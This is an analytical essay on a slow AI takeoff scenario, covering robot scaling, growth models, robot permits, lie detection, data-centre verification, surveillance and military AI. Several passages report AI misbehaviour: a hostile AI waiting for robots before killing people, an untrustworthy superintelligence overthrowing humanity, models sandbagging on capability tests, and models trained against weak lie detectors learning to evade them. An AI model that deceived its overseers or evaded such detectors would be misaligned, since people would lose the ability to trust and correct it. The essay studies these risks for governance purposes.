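Robots are multiplying much more slowly than that now. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely by type. Humanoid makers could build roughly 500,000 robots a year before running out of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Epoch AI says that is about 30 times current output, which implies that they now make around 17,000 a year.

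Binder cites another Epoch AI estimate, that 5 to 15 million humanoids a year would be plausible by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Production would have to double about every six months to reach even the lower figure by the end of 2030. At the present average growth rate for all robots, getting there would take about 25 years.

Prices are more encouraging. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) put the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumed that it would fall by 20 percent with every doubling of production, as the cost of solar power has. Ten doublings would bring it down to about $10,000. According to Binder, the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Unitree makes more humanoids than anyone else.

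Tesla has had more trouble. Elon Musk predicted that thousands of its Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. In July 2026 the company was still installing its first production lines and had not disclosed any verified robots from them. Musk told analysts that Optimus would be harder to scale up than any other product Tesla had made, because everything in it is new and no supply chain exists. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* also finds that suppliers of many critical parts are at an early stage.

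Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are far from being able to build a power station. Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, and McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* predicts that companies will use them only in pilot projects until battery life improves. Binder's estimate that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks assumes it works around the clock. If it worked half the time, it would still pay for itself in twelve weeks, so battery life matters less than whether the robot can do the job reliably.

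### What could slow the growth?

Binder thinks dexterity is mainly a problem of control. People have operated remote manipulators since the late 1940s to handle radioactive material, build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. If a human mind can do so much with such crude hardware, an equally capable AI should be able to as well. This is a good argument that robot bodies are nearly good enough. It doesn't show how soon AI will control them well, because the AI systems that now prove theorems had vast amounts of text to learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect, though a slow takeoff leaves more time to collect it.

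Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle. Mining is about 1 percent of output in Binder's economy, so even a large rise in its costs slows growth only slightly. He estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77. But building enough capital for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen Binder's basic doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, and nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4. The switch would therefore slow the explosion without preventing it, though the first doubling of energy supply would still take years.

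Economists raise a more general objection. Jones and Tonetti treat the tasks in an economy as links in a chain, so the tasks machines can't do limit total output, however cheap the rest become. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. But if people must do one task in four, the limit is fourfold, which is only two doublings. Binder may well be right that a much larger machine economy would automate the last tasks. His reply works best when few tasks are left and people can easily learn them.

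The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises the theory behind some of the forecasts. In the usual textbook formula,

*Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)*

output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L. If α is one third, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26 percent. Forecasts of explosive growth often use a version in which α is 1, so that twice the machines make twice the output. Binder avoids this formula by tracking what each industry physically needs, but he still assumes that output rises in proportion to the machines. That is reasonable if robots really replace all labour, because doubling the machines then doubles the workers too. If they replace only part of it, the textbook formula is closer to the truth.

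Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI will automate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a wide range of models and finds that when capital can copy itself in this way, growth typically speeds up and workers' share of income falls. Forecasts that assume less automation predict much less growth. A growth model from RAND, a policy research organisation, adds 3.8 percentage points a year to growth if countries embrace AI agents instead of limiting AI to tools. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32 percent higher by 2030. Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI projected growth of about 10 percent a year by 2035, which they expected economists to find far too high and AI researchers far too low.

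Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy the output if workers had lost their wages, and whether the boom would drive up the price of energy and materials. Binder agrees that physical goods would become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery. The lack of customers is a weaker objection, since most of the output would be machines, factories and power stations, which companies and governments would buy. Such an economy could grow very fast without making ordinary people any richer.

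Governments could forbid robots from multiplying. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder doubts that a ban would last, because a state that refused robots would see its neighbours get rich. A government can also allow robots in one place without changing the rules everywhere. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones for robot factories, free of the usual red tape. A few zones with good ports and plenty of electricity might be enough to start an industrial explosion, even if most voters never wanted robots in their own towns.

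Vasco Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, fairly complains that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder's calculations make it hard to argue that steel, copper or factory space would hold growth to a few percent a year after full automation. Whether full automation will arrive in the early 2030s, as AI 2040 requires, is a separate question, and the current output of 17,000 humanoid robots a year is little evidence that it will.

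### When nobody needs workers

At first, a robot boom could help people who work with their hands. Builders, electricians and machinists would be scarce while companies rushed to build factories, and Binder thinks the number of people in factories might well rise. Forethought expects many office workers to join them once AI has taken over their old jobs. For a few years, until robots can wire a factory themselves, a strike by electricians could hold up the whole expansion.

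Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in AI 2040, annual growth reaches about 85 percent by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, compared with about 60 percent of American adults now. Robots have built people new homes, goods are extremely cheap, and everyone feels very rich compared with a decade earlier. Kokotajlo expects most people to welcome the wealth but find the social changes bewildering and scary.

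Citizens would also lose political power. Governments have had a reason to listen to their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder compares a fully automated state to one funded by oil, whose rulers can ignore the population and often do. Kokotajlo worries that governments would care less about people who are "just mouths to feed". Oil wealth has not had this effect in Norway, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. Citizens would do better to secure their rights while the economy still depends on their work, and a slow takeoff would give them more time to do so.

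A slow takeoff also removes the need for human labor, which might otherwise restrain a hostile AI. In AI 2027, the AI doesn't kill people until there are enough robots to do without them. In AI 2040, robots already do most physical work when the climb to superintelligence begins, so an untrustworthy superintelligence would not have to wait. Forethought argues more generally that a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner. If Plan A's researchers have not made AI trustworthy by 2040, the robots would make that failure worse.

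Robots could speed up other inventions by building more laboratories and running them all night. Adult gene editing and brain implants would benefit most, since both need many experiments. Some states would gain more than others. If their economies doubled every year, a state with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

### Robot permits and the citizen's dividend

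The governments in AI 2040 decide that such growth is too destabilising and limit it to about one doubling a year. They use cap and trade, which many countries already apply to carbon emissions. The government sells a fixed number of permits, which companies can then trade. In the scenario, companies need permits for computing power and robots, and the revenue pays for the citizen's dividend.

By a rough calculation, the dividend could become large. Binder estimates that a robot working nearly full time would produce about $260,000 of value a year at today's wages. If companies paid $200,000 a year for each permit and the United States issued 30 million, the government would collect $6 trillion a year, or about $17,600 for every American. The price of a permit would fall as robots became common and their work less valuable, but the number of permits would double every year.

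Robot permits would fund the dividend only if the cap held growth back. Companies would compete for permits if robots could double every six months, but if doubling took two years, there would be permits to spare and nobody would pay for them. Binder's estimates fall on both sides of the limit, and growth would probably be below it in the early years, when office workers were losing their jobs. Governments would then have to pay the dividend out of permits for computing power or ordinary taxes.

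Larsen's *Plan A* research list leaves open how to define the cap. Governments can compare AI chips by the number of operations they perform per second, but according to the list, robots have no natural measure of performance. If the government counted machines, companies would build bigger ones with more arms. A limit on weight would favour light, fast machines, and a limit on motor power would penalise excavators more than the small robots that might replace most workers. Inspectors would also have to decide whether an automated lathe or a driverless lorry is a robot. Larsen asks other researchers for a workable definition or a different way to limit growth.

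One possibility is to limit the chips that control the robots. Binder uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about a quadrillion operations per second, so a server with eight current chips could run about 30 robots. A million robots would need roughly 270,000 chips, and Plan A's inspectors would already be tracking chips in such numbers. But the estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and a robot that only welds needs much less computing power than a brain. The same chips would also run more robots as control software improved.

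Larsen also calls the team's economic model "scrappy" and points readers to Binder's series for better estimates of robot doubling times. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the scenario's growth figures are too optimistic but that the plan would survive much slower growth. That is true of the agreement on AI, which doesn't depend on robots, but the dividend is more vulnerable to slower growth. If AI takes over office work on schedule and robots arrive ten years late, millions of people will need the payment before there are robots to fund it.

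Even a generous dividend would not restore the influence that people had as workers, because the government could cut it. Kokotajlo therefore combines it with openness about how companies train their AIs and with AI tools that help voters monitor their leaders. Governments could also divide the permits equally among citizens, who could sell them to companies. Citizens would then own something the robot economy needed, as long as the law protected their ownership.

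## What would reliable lie detection and AI surveillance change?

Inspectors can count chips and robots only at the sites they know about. With a reliable method of detecting lies, they could learn whether a government has hidden other sites by questioning the people who would have to know. In AI 2040, inspectors have such a method by about 2037. A ruler who obtained it could use it to find out which officials were loyal.

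### Testing models and testing people

Researchers use the phrase "lie detector" both for tools that test people and for tools that test AI models, and progress on one does little for the other. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, defines a model lie detector as a method that classifies whether a statement is a lie for a given model. Some detectors use only what the model writes, while others examine the numbers inside the model as it works out an answer, which FAR.AI considers more promising. According to Shallow Review's *Lie and deception detectors*, some researchers count a statement as a lie only if the model intends to deceive, while others count any statement the model believes to be false.

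Companies could use these detectors to audit a model before release, or to catch one that deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Unlike someone questioning a person, a company can copy the model, ask it the same question thousands of times, read every number inside it and erase its memory of the interview.

Training a model with a mediocre lie detector can make the model deceptive. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) tested the use of detectors in training with 65,000 synthetic conversations. Accurate detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models, but with poor ones more than 80 percent of responses became deceptive. This happens because a model can learn to evade a weak detector instead of learning to tell the truth.

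In AI 2040, lie detectors for AI models become reliable in 2037. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario on the forum LessWrong, raises the problem that an AI could still pass the test if it mistakenly believed that its aims matched ours. Similarly, a minister whose generals never told him about a secret data centre could pass while denying that it exists.

### How well can anyone catch a human lie?

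People are poor at detecting lies without help. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people correctly judged whether someone was lying 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure, heart rate and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Usually the examiner compares how the person reacts to the questions that matter and to vaguer ones, such as whether the person has ever betrayed a friend. The theory is that innocent people worry more about the vague questions and guilty people worry more about the ones that matter.

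A US National Research Council committee reviewed the evidence on polygraph accuracy in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, so a coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median score in laboratory studies was 0.86. But most of these studies used mock crimes in which the volunteers had little to lose, and the committee thought accuracy in real investigations was almost certainly lower.

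It expected screening to be even less accurate. A question about a particular event, such as whether an employee took a certain file home yesterday, has a clear answer. But someone who is asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know what counts. Questions about a covert project would fall in between. "Have you visited an undeclared data centre?" is fairly specific, while "Do you know of any breach of the treaty?" is not.

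The committee did not expect better equipment to help much. A polygraph measures arousal, and an honest person who fears being disbelieved may react just as a liar does. The committee also warned that people can deliberately change all the responses a polygraph measures, and that spies have the strongest reasons to learn how. An AI that analysed the same recordings would face both problems, so a reliable detector probably has to measure something closer to what a person knows or believes.

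Researchers have tried to detect lies with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain. On average, some regions are more active when people lie. In a 2011 experiment by Giorgio Ganis and colleagues, volunteers concealed their own birth dates, and the scans identified every liar at first. After the volunteers learned to make tiny finger or toe movements at the right moments, the scans identified only a third of them. People can also ruin a scan by refusing to keep still.

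Another method uses electrodes on the scalp to detect recognition. A few hundred milliseconds after people see something meaningful to them, their brains produce a characteristic wave, whether or not they say anything. John Meixner and Peter Rosenfeld tested this in 2011 on volunteers who had planned a mock terrorist attack. Even when the analysts did not know the details of the plans in advance, they identified 10 of the 12 planners and 20 of those 10 planners' 30 details. For a treaty, this may be more useful than a polygraph, because inspectors could show officials a list of possible sites and see which names produced the wave. But the result comes from 12 volunteers with a pretend plot, and it may not hold for trained officials protecting a state secret.

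Machine-learning methods look for patterns in recordings or transcripts labelled as true or false. In a 2024 study by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, a language model trained on statements about people's weekend plans classified 67 percent correctly. In 2025, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine published twelve experiments in which general-purpose AI models judged people's honesty. In short interrogations, the models caught 86 percent of the lies but accepted only about 20 percent of the true statements. If lies and truths were equally common, they would have been right about 53 percent of the time. Better models may improve on this, but they need examples of serious lies to learn from, and researchers seldom know for certain who was lying in serious cases.

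None of these results comes near the reliability that AI 2040 describes. The AI Futures Project's two-in-three odds on a reliable human lie detector therefore depend on expected progress in AI-driven neuroscience. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, the LessWrong reviewer puts the chance that reliable lie detection arrives in time at about 70 percent, and thinks the scenario's hopeful tone depends heavily on it.

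### Ten officials among ten thousand

Suppose that a detector catches 90 percent of liars and wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest people. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, its accuracy index would be about 0.995, far above the polygraph's. Inspectors use it on 10,000 officials, of whom ten know about a covert project and deny it. The expected results are

*true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9*

*false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100*

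Only about one flagged official in twelve is lying, because there are so many honest officials that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

With an ordinary polygraph the results would be much worse. The National Research Council considered a similar case of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and generously assumed an accuracy index of 0.90. If the threshold for failing were set to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would fail too. Raising it until only 39 loyal employees failed would let eight of the spies through. The council's committee concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to justify relying on them for security screening of federal employees. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories were the committee's main concern, later cut the number of employees subject to screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according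 to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

Doctors handle the same difficulty by giving patients who test positive a second, different test. Inspectors could do this too, but whether it works depends on what causes the errors. If the errors are random and independent, a second test clears 99 of the 100 honest people who failed the first. But people who failed because of something lasting, such as an anxious temperament, will fail again.

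| What causes the errors | Tests, all of which a person must fail | Liars flagged, of 10 | Honest people flagged, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 | 9 | 100 |
| Chance | 2 | 8.1 | 1 |
| Chance | 3 | 7.3 | 0.01 |
| Lasting traits for half the false alarms, otherwise chance | 2 | 8.1 | 50 |
| Lasting traits | 2 | 9 | 100 |

In the fourth row, about 50 honest people fail however often inspectors repeat the test. Lasting traits also protect some liars. If the tenth official passed because of special training, more tests of the same kind will not catch that person. Inspectors would do better to combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as a recognition test, a search of travel records and an ordinary interview. The National Research Council thought such combinations should work in theory but found no serious studies of them.

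Inspectors can also start with fewer people. If only 200 officials manage electricity, chip imports and military computing, and the ten liars are among them, one round of testing produces nine true alarms and about two false ones. A government might respond by keeping its project away from the officials inspectors are most likely to question.

### What would a treaty gain?

Treaty inspectors mainly need to know whether a covert project exists, which is in some ways easier than identifying a particular spy, as a security agency must. If there were no project, one round of testing would flag about 100 of the 10,000 officials. With a project, it would flag about 109, but chance alone would produce a total that high about one time in five. Two rounds with independent errors would flag one person in both rounds if there were no project and nine if there were. Without a project, chance would produce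 a total that high only about once in a million times.

A large project is also harder to conceal than a small one. If ten people know about it and a weak detector has a 30 percent chance of catching each of them, the chance that at least one fails the test is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. A data centre big enough to matter would need engineers, guards, electricians and drivers, so many more than ten people would know something. This calculation again assumes that the detector's errors are independent. If an intelligence service trains everyone on the project to beat the test, they may all pass.

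AI 2040 also claims that international agreements become more stable than ever once lie detection works on humans, because a government that plans to cheat needs an excuse for refusing to prove its innocence. This could ease an old problem between rising and declining powers. A rising state can promise to behave well when it is stronger, but its rival has no reason to believe it and may prefer to fight before then. A lie detector could show that the present leader means the promise, but that leader could have a change of heart or be replaced, so the two sides would have to repeat the questioning every year or so.

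Officials also have legitimate secrets. Twenty truthful yes-or-no answers can identify one location among a million, so a rival that could ask anything could find missile submarines as easily as hidden chips. Neither government would agree to open-ended questioning of its senior officers, so the two sides would have to agree on a short list of questions beforehand. Some of the best questions for finding a covert project would be too revealing to include.

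### How much computing power could a state hide?

Whether inspectors need this help depends on how much they would miss without it. In *Introducing Plan A*, 1.5 percent of existing AI chips remain untraced. A reader of Larsen's *Plan A* research list quotes the scenario's supplement on covert projects, which estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

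These figures measure different things. Alexander's 1.5 percent is the share of chips that tracing fails to find, and he assumes, as a worst case, that a government has hidden all of them. The supplement estimates the share that one government could obtain. The top of its 80 percent interval is 1.4 percent, which leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance of a higher figure, so Alexander's number is close to the supplement's bad case. He also sometimes applies the 1.5 percent to China's own chips instead of the world's, which would make the hidden stock much smaller.

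Forecasters count computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The AI Futures Project puts the world's stock at about 200 million of these at the start of 2029, and the table uses that number to convert the percentages.

| Estimate | What it covers | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Introducing Plan A* | All chips left untraced | 1.5% | 3 million |
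| AI 2040 supplement, range | What China could divert | 0.1–1.4% | 0.2–2.8 million |
| AI 2040 supplement, median | The same, before any later detection | About 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| AI 2040, story of a covert project | What the project has in the story | 0.25% | 0.5 million |

The last project in the table would have about 1/200 of the computing power the AI Futures Project expects companies to use for AI research. If Larsen's estimate of how less computing power slows a takeoff still applied to a cut that large, one year's progress would take about sixty years. The team expects a covert project to need much less time than that, but still more than a decade. A hidden project could use algorithms that companies publish, and Plan A requires companies to publish nearly all their research. A reader who worked through the story thought the project would reach superintelligence in about 2044.

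Chip smuggling is a real case to compare with these estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That was about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time, twice Alexander's figure, and roughly a third of the AI computing power in China. It is also more than the covert project has in AI 2040.

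The comparison makes hiding chips look easier than it would be. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and buyers can run them in ordinary data centres, which China could declare under a treaty. A covert project would have to hide its chips and their power supply for years. Still, investigators know little about the trade. Public allegations account for fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI had to guess what share of diversion becomes public. Its median guess was 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

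Plan A's inspectors would trace chips partly through customer records, which can fail to show where the chips went. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes a Singaporean company, Megaspeed, that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and has a complex set of owners with possible ties to China. A lie detector would be useful in such a case because the inspectors would already know whom to question, so they would flag few innocent people by mistake.

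### Watching a data centre without reading its secrets

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. A company will not want a rival state to see its models or its customers' messages, so engineers are working on privacy-preserving monitoring, which checks whether a data centre complies with the rules without revealing anything else about its work.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, outlines a scheme in which inspectors install simple verification hardware in each data centre, and the two sides build a separate, jointly checked data centre to run the private computations. In such a system, the hardware might record a short mathematical fingerprint of each piece of work that nobody could use to reconstruct the work. After the company declares what it ran, computers in the joint centre rerun a random sample of it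 from the company's code and data, compare the results with the fingerprints, and report only whether they match.

Even a small sample would probably catch a long violation. If the joint centre rechecks 1 percent of the pieces and a forbidden training run covers 300 pieces, the centre has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all of them.

The Oxford report concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres in this way within a few years if they made a serious effort. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project thinks that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. That is cheap for such an important treaty, but few people are working on verification. About 40 people attended what Cankaya describes, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*,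 as the first workshop of its kind.

Monitoring of this kind works only at sites a government has declared. Larsen's *Plan A* research list therefore pairs it with lie detectors, under the heading "silver bullet" technologies against covert projects. Officials questioned with a lie detector could reveal an undeclared site, and the monitoring hardware could check everything that happens at the declared ones.

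People would still have to act on what lie detectors and surveillance reveal. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* observes that in AI 2040's own account of how the plan might fail, the monitoring works, but the people in charge explain the warnings away. A regulator must decide, for example, whether a missing batch of chips is a bookkeeping error or the start of a covert project. Lie detectors would expose a regulator who knowingly buried a report, but not one who had sincerely convinced himself that nothing was wrong.

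### Testing loyalty

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage. He warned that a dictator could have loyal AIs assess every citizen for dissent, with "near-perfect lie detection rooting out any disloyalty" (quoted in 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI*). Robots would replace the police and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an order.

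The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed 205 of them in coups. Such plots can succeed because a ruler can't tell which insiders are plotting. If a ruler could test them all every month with a reliable lie detector, the most common threat to dictators would largely disappear.

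A ruler could also manage with a much less accurate detector than treaty inspectors need. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 officials are disloyal, and that a test as good as the one in the National Research Council's example catches 80 percent of them but also flags 16 percent of the loyal officials. It would flag 80 disloyal officials and about 1,600 loyal ones. That many false accusations by inspectors would wreck a treaty, but a ruler might be willing to dismiss everyone who failed. Lie detectors could therefore strengthen dictators years before they were accurate enough to help enforce an agreement.

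Lie detectors may change how people behave even if they don't work. The National Research Council thought polygraphs could deter people and prompt confessions because people believe in them, whatever their accuracy. An official who thinks a lie detector can read his mind will be careful about what he says to his colleagues.

Recent events at the FBI show how loyalty testing can begin with existing polygraphs. Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, relays reports from 2025 that the bureau had polygraphed dozens of staff as its director, Kash Patel, looked for people who had leaked to journalists or criticised him. At least one senior employee was reportedly asked about negative remarks concerning Patel. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Patel denied ordering any polygraph tests, though the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker notes that several people familiar with the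 tests had told the *New York Times* that he did.

Patel also gave waivers to two of his senior staff who did not clear their polygraph exams, which allowed them to get high-level security clearances, according to officials cited by Defense One (2025). A waiver may sometimes be fair, since polygraphs are unreliable. But if the person at the top decides who takes the test, which questions are asked and whose failure counts, a more accurate lie detector would only make that person more powerful.

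### What AI surveillance already does

Surveillance can cover a whole population, whereas a lie detector requires each person to sit for a test. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that advanced chips power an extensive Chinese surveillance system aimed at religious and ethnic minorities and political dissidents. The best-documented part is in the Xinjiang region, where a police platform combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and flags people for investigation. According to leaked documents that journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of 2017, and the authorities, evidently not deterred by the risk of false alarms, sent over 15,000 of them to what they called education and training.

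Newer language models could read and summarise what such systems collect. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently linked to the Chinese government, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help write proposals for monitoring tools. One proposed tool would have tracked the movements of Uyghurs, the main minority in Xinjiang. Democracies use AI surveillance too. American immigration officers have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from a photograph of their face.

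Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) warns that future AI systems could detect every act of littering or jaywalking, enter it in the offender's official record and issue a fine at once, much as speed cameras do for drivers. Human attention has always limited surveillance, because a police force could never listen to everyone. AI removes that limit. In Plan A, the genius-level AIs of the mid-2030s would be numerous enough to read everything everyone wrote.

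An AI treaty could be a reason to build such a system. Plan S relies partly on AI research becoming as taboo as human cloning. The LessWrong reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, the reviewer expects that slowing research tenfold would require massive, intrusive surveillance with AI's help and lead to many disputes about where forbidden research begins. The reviewer also sees only a modest window between when AI becomes good enough to enforce the slowdown and when it is too late to slow down.

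Plan A needs less surveillance because large data centres are hard to hide, but that advantage shrinks as chips and algorithms improve. Alexander grants in *Introducing Plan A* that stopping this improvement entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked what had happened to mass surveillance in the scenario. The question is fair, because the scenario gives governments AI workers to carry out mass surveillance and a treaty to justify it.

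### Who would ask the questions?

Larsen acknowledges in the *Plan A* research list that lie detectors have downsides, but he thinks speeding up their development would be good on balance, as long as developers work openly so that no single government or other actor can capture the technology.

Developing lie detectors openly makes most sense for treaties. Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's machine to clear the other's officials, so both would have to understand the design and build their own copies. Open development would also let independent scientists expose a detector that did not work. If the technology spread widely, voters could ask candidates to take the test, and shareholders could ask the head of an AI company whether the company had trained its models to secretly serve him.

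Publishing the design would help liars as well. Anyone with a copy of the detector could practise until they passed, just as Cundy's models learned to get past weak detectors. A state with a covert project would have a strong reason to train its staff this way. Inspectors could keep some details secret, but then the other side would have less reason to trust the detector.

A more serious weakness in Larsen's argument is that open development would let more people build a lie detector but would not give them the power to make others take the test. A dictator could build one from the published design and test every colonel in the army. The colonels could build one too, but they could not force the dictator to take the test. Open development would prevent a monopoly on lie detection, which is worth doing, but most of the danger Aschenbrenner described would remain.

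Limits on compulsion would do more to prevent it. Since 1988, US federal law has barred most private employers from using polygraphs on staff and job applicants, but it exempts government employers, who matter most here. Under a treaty, examiners from both countries could work together and ask only the agreed questions. Their equipment could release a result without keeping the recording, much as a monitored data centre would report only whether its work matched. The treaty's rules could also cover heads of government, with no waivers.

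Such rules would be hard to limit. If a cheating government has to justify refusing the test, so does an innocent official who objects to it on principle, and soon nobody can refuse. Once thousands of officials answer the treaty questions every year, a leader could test their loyalty by adding one more question. In a democracy, courts and legislatures could stop this, but they would have to settle the rules before the machines worked well, when officials who opposed the leader could still keep their opinions to themselves.

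## How would new military technology affect a slow takeoff?

Inspectors and lie detectors can show a government what its rival is building, but they can't stop the rival from becoming so strong that it no longer needs the agreement. Forecasters call a lead that large, enough to overpower all rivals, a decisive strategic advantage. In a one-year takeoff, a state would probably gain this advantage from superintelligence itself. In a slower takeoff, AI of roughly human ability would have years to strengthen armies before superintelligence arrived. It could speed up weapons research, control large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, and enlarge the economy that pays for both.

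### Faster research and cheaper weapons

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper that OpenAI published after interviews with senior national security experts, gives an example of how faster research could affect submarines. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but the science of detecting it would already have reached the level once expected fifty years after its retirement.

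The factor of ten is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues quote experts who disagree widely about it. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could even slow science down, because researchers may keep a flawed theory for longer if AI helps them make good predictions from it. Trials at sea also take time. If they take up a quarter of research time now and don't speed up, doing everything else ten times faster makes the research only about three times faster overall, and the decade brings about thirty years of progress. In 2040, a new submarine would then face sensors otherwise expected in the 2060s, which would still be a serious problem for its designers.

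Drones take much less time to build and test than submarines, and Ukraine has already used them effectively against Russia. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed drones with Rodriguez in October 2025. By then, Ukraine had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small boats packed with explosives and used them to sink or damage several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Tens of thousands of drones were flying over the front lines, but people controlled most of them remotely, and the drones hardly worked together.

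Scharre expects the larger change to come from swarms, in which thousands of drones coordinate their own movements. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. Software could direct 10,000 drones to attack from several sides at once and adjust the plan as the enemy moved. An army would no longer need a pilot for each drone, so the size of its fleet would depend mainly on its factories. That could favour China. A critic of the AI Futures Project notes that China already leads the United States in making batteries, small drones and industrial robots. The country with the lead in AI models might therefore not lead in swarms.

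More drones do not always favour the attacker. In Ukraine, they have helped keep the front lines still because each side can see the other gathering troops for an assault.

### How quickly do armies adopt AI?

Scharre thinks swarms will take several decades to transform war. AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the American defence budget, and armies tend to be reluctant to adopt new weapons, as the cavalry was with tanks. He argues that finding the best way to use a weapon matters more than having it first. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces can absorb it.

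On Scharre's timetable, superintelligence would arrive before the swarms even in AI 2040. But he gave that timetable before the latest evidence that AI research is accelerating, and a war can change an army's habits quickly, as in the American campaign in Iran. According to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours after the war began in February 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams sharing the work around the clock would have had less than half an hour to check each target, unless planners had checked some beforehand.

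One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials cited in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had published no findings by late November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. Until the Pentagon explains what happened, outsiders cannot know whether a person had time to notice the mistake.

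Some defensive weapons already work too fast for a person to approve each shot. Since at least the 1980s, navies have had air defences with an automatic mode that detects and shoots down incoming missiles. American Patriot batteries were involved in several friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Scharre fears that if both sides ran whole fronts this way, they could start a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene. Two armies at war have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt trading when prices fall too fast.

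In a slow takeoff, military power will probably change more slowly than weapons research at first. The state with the best AI may gain less than a rival whose army reorganises faster. Both governments would find it hard to tell who was ahead, because they can count tanks in satellite images but can't judge the quality of a drone swarm's software that way. This uncertainty could raise the risk of war, since wars sometimes begin because both sides think they would win.

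### When one economy outgrows another

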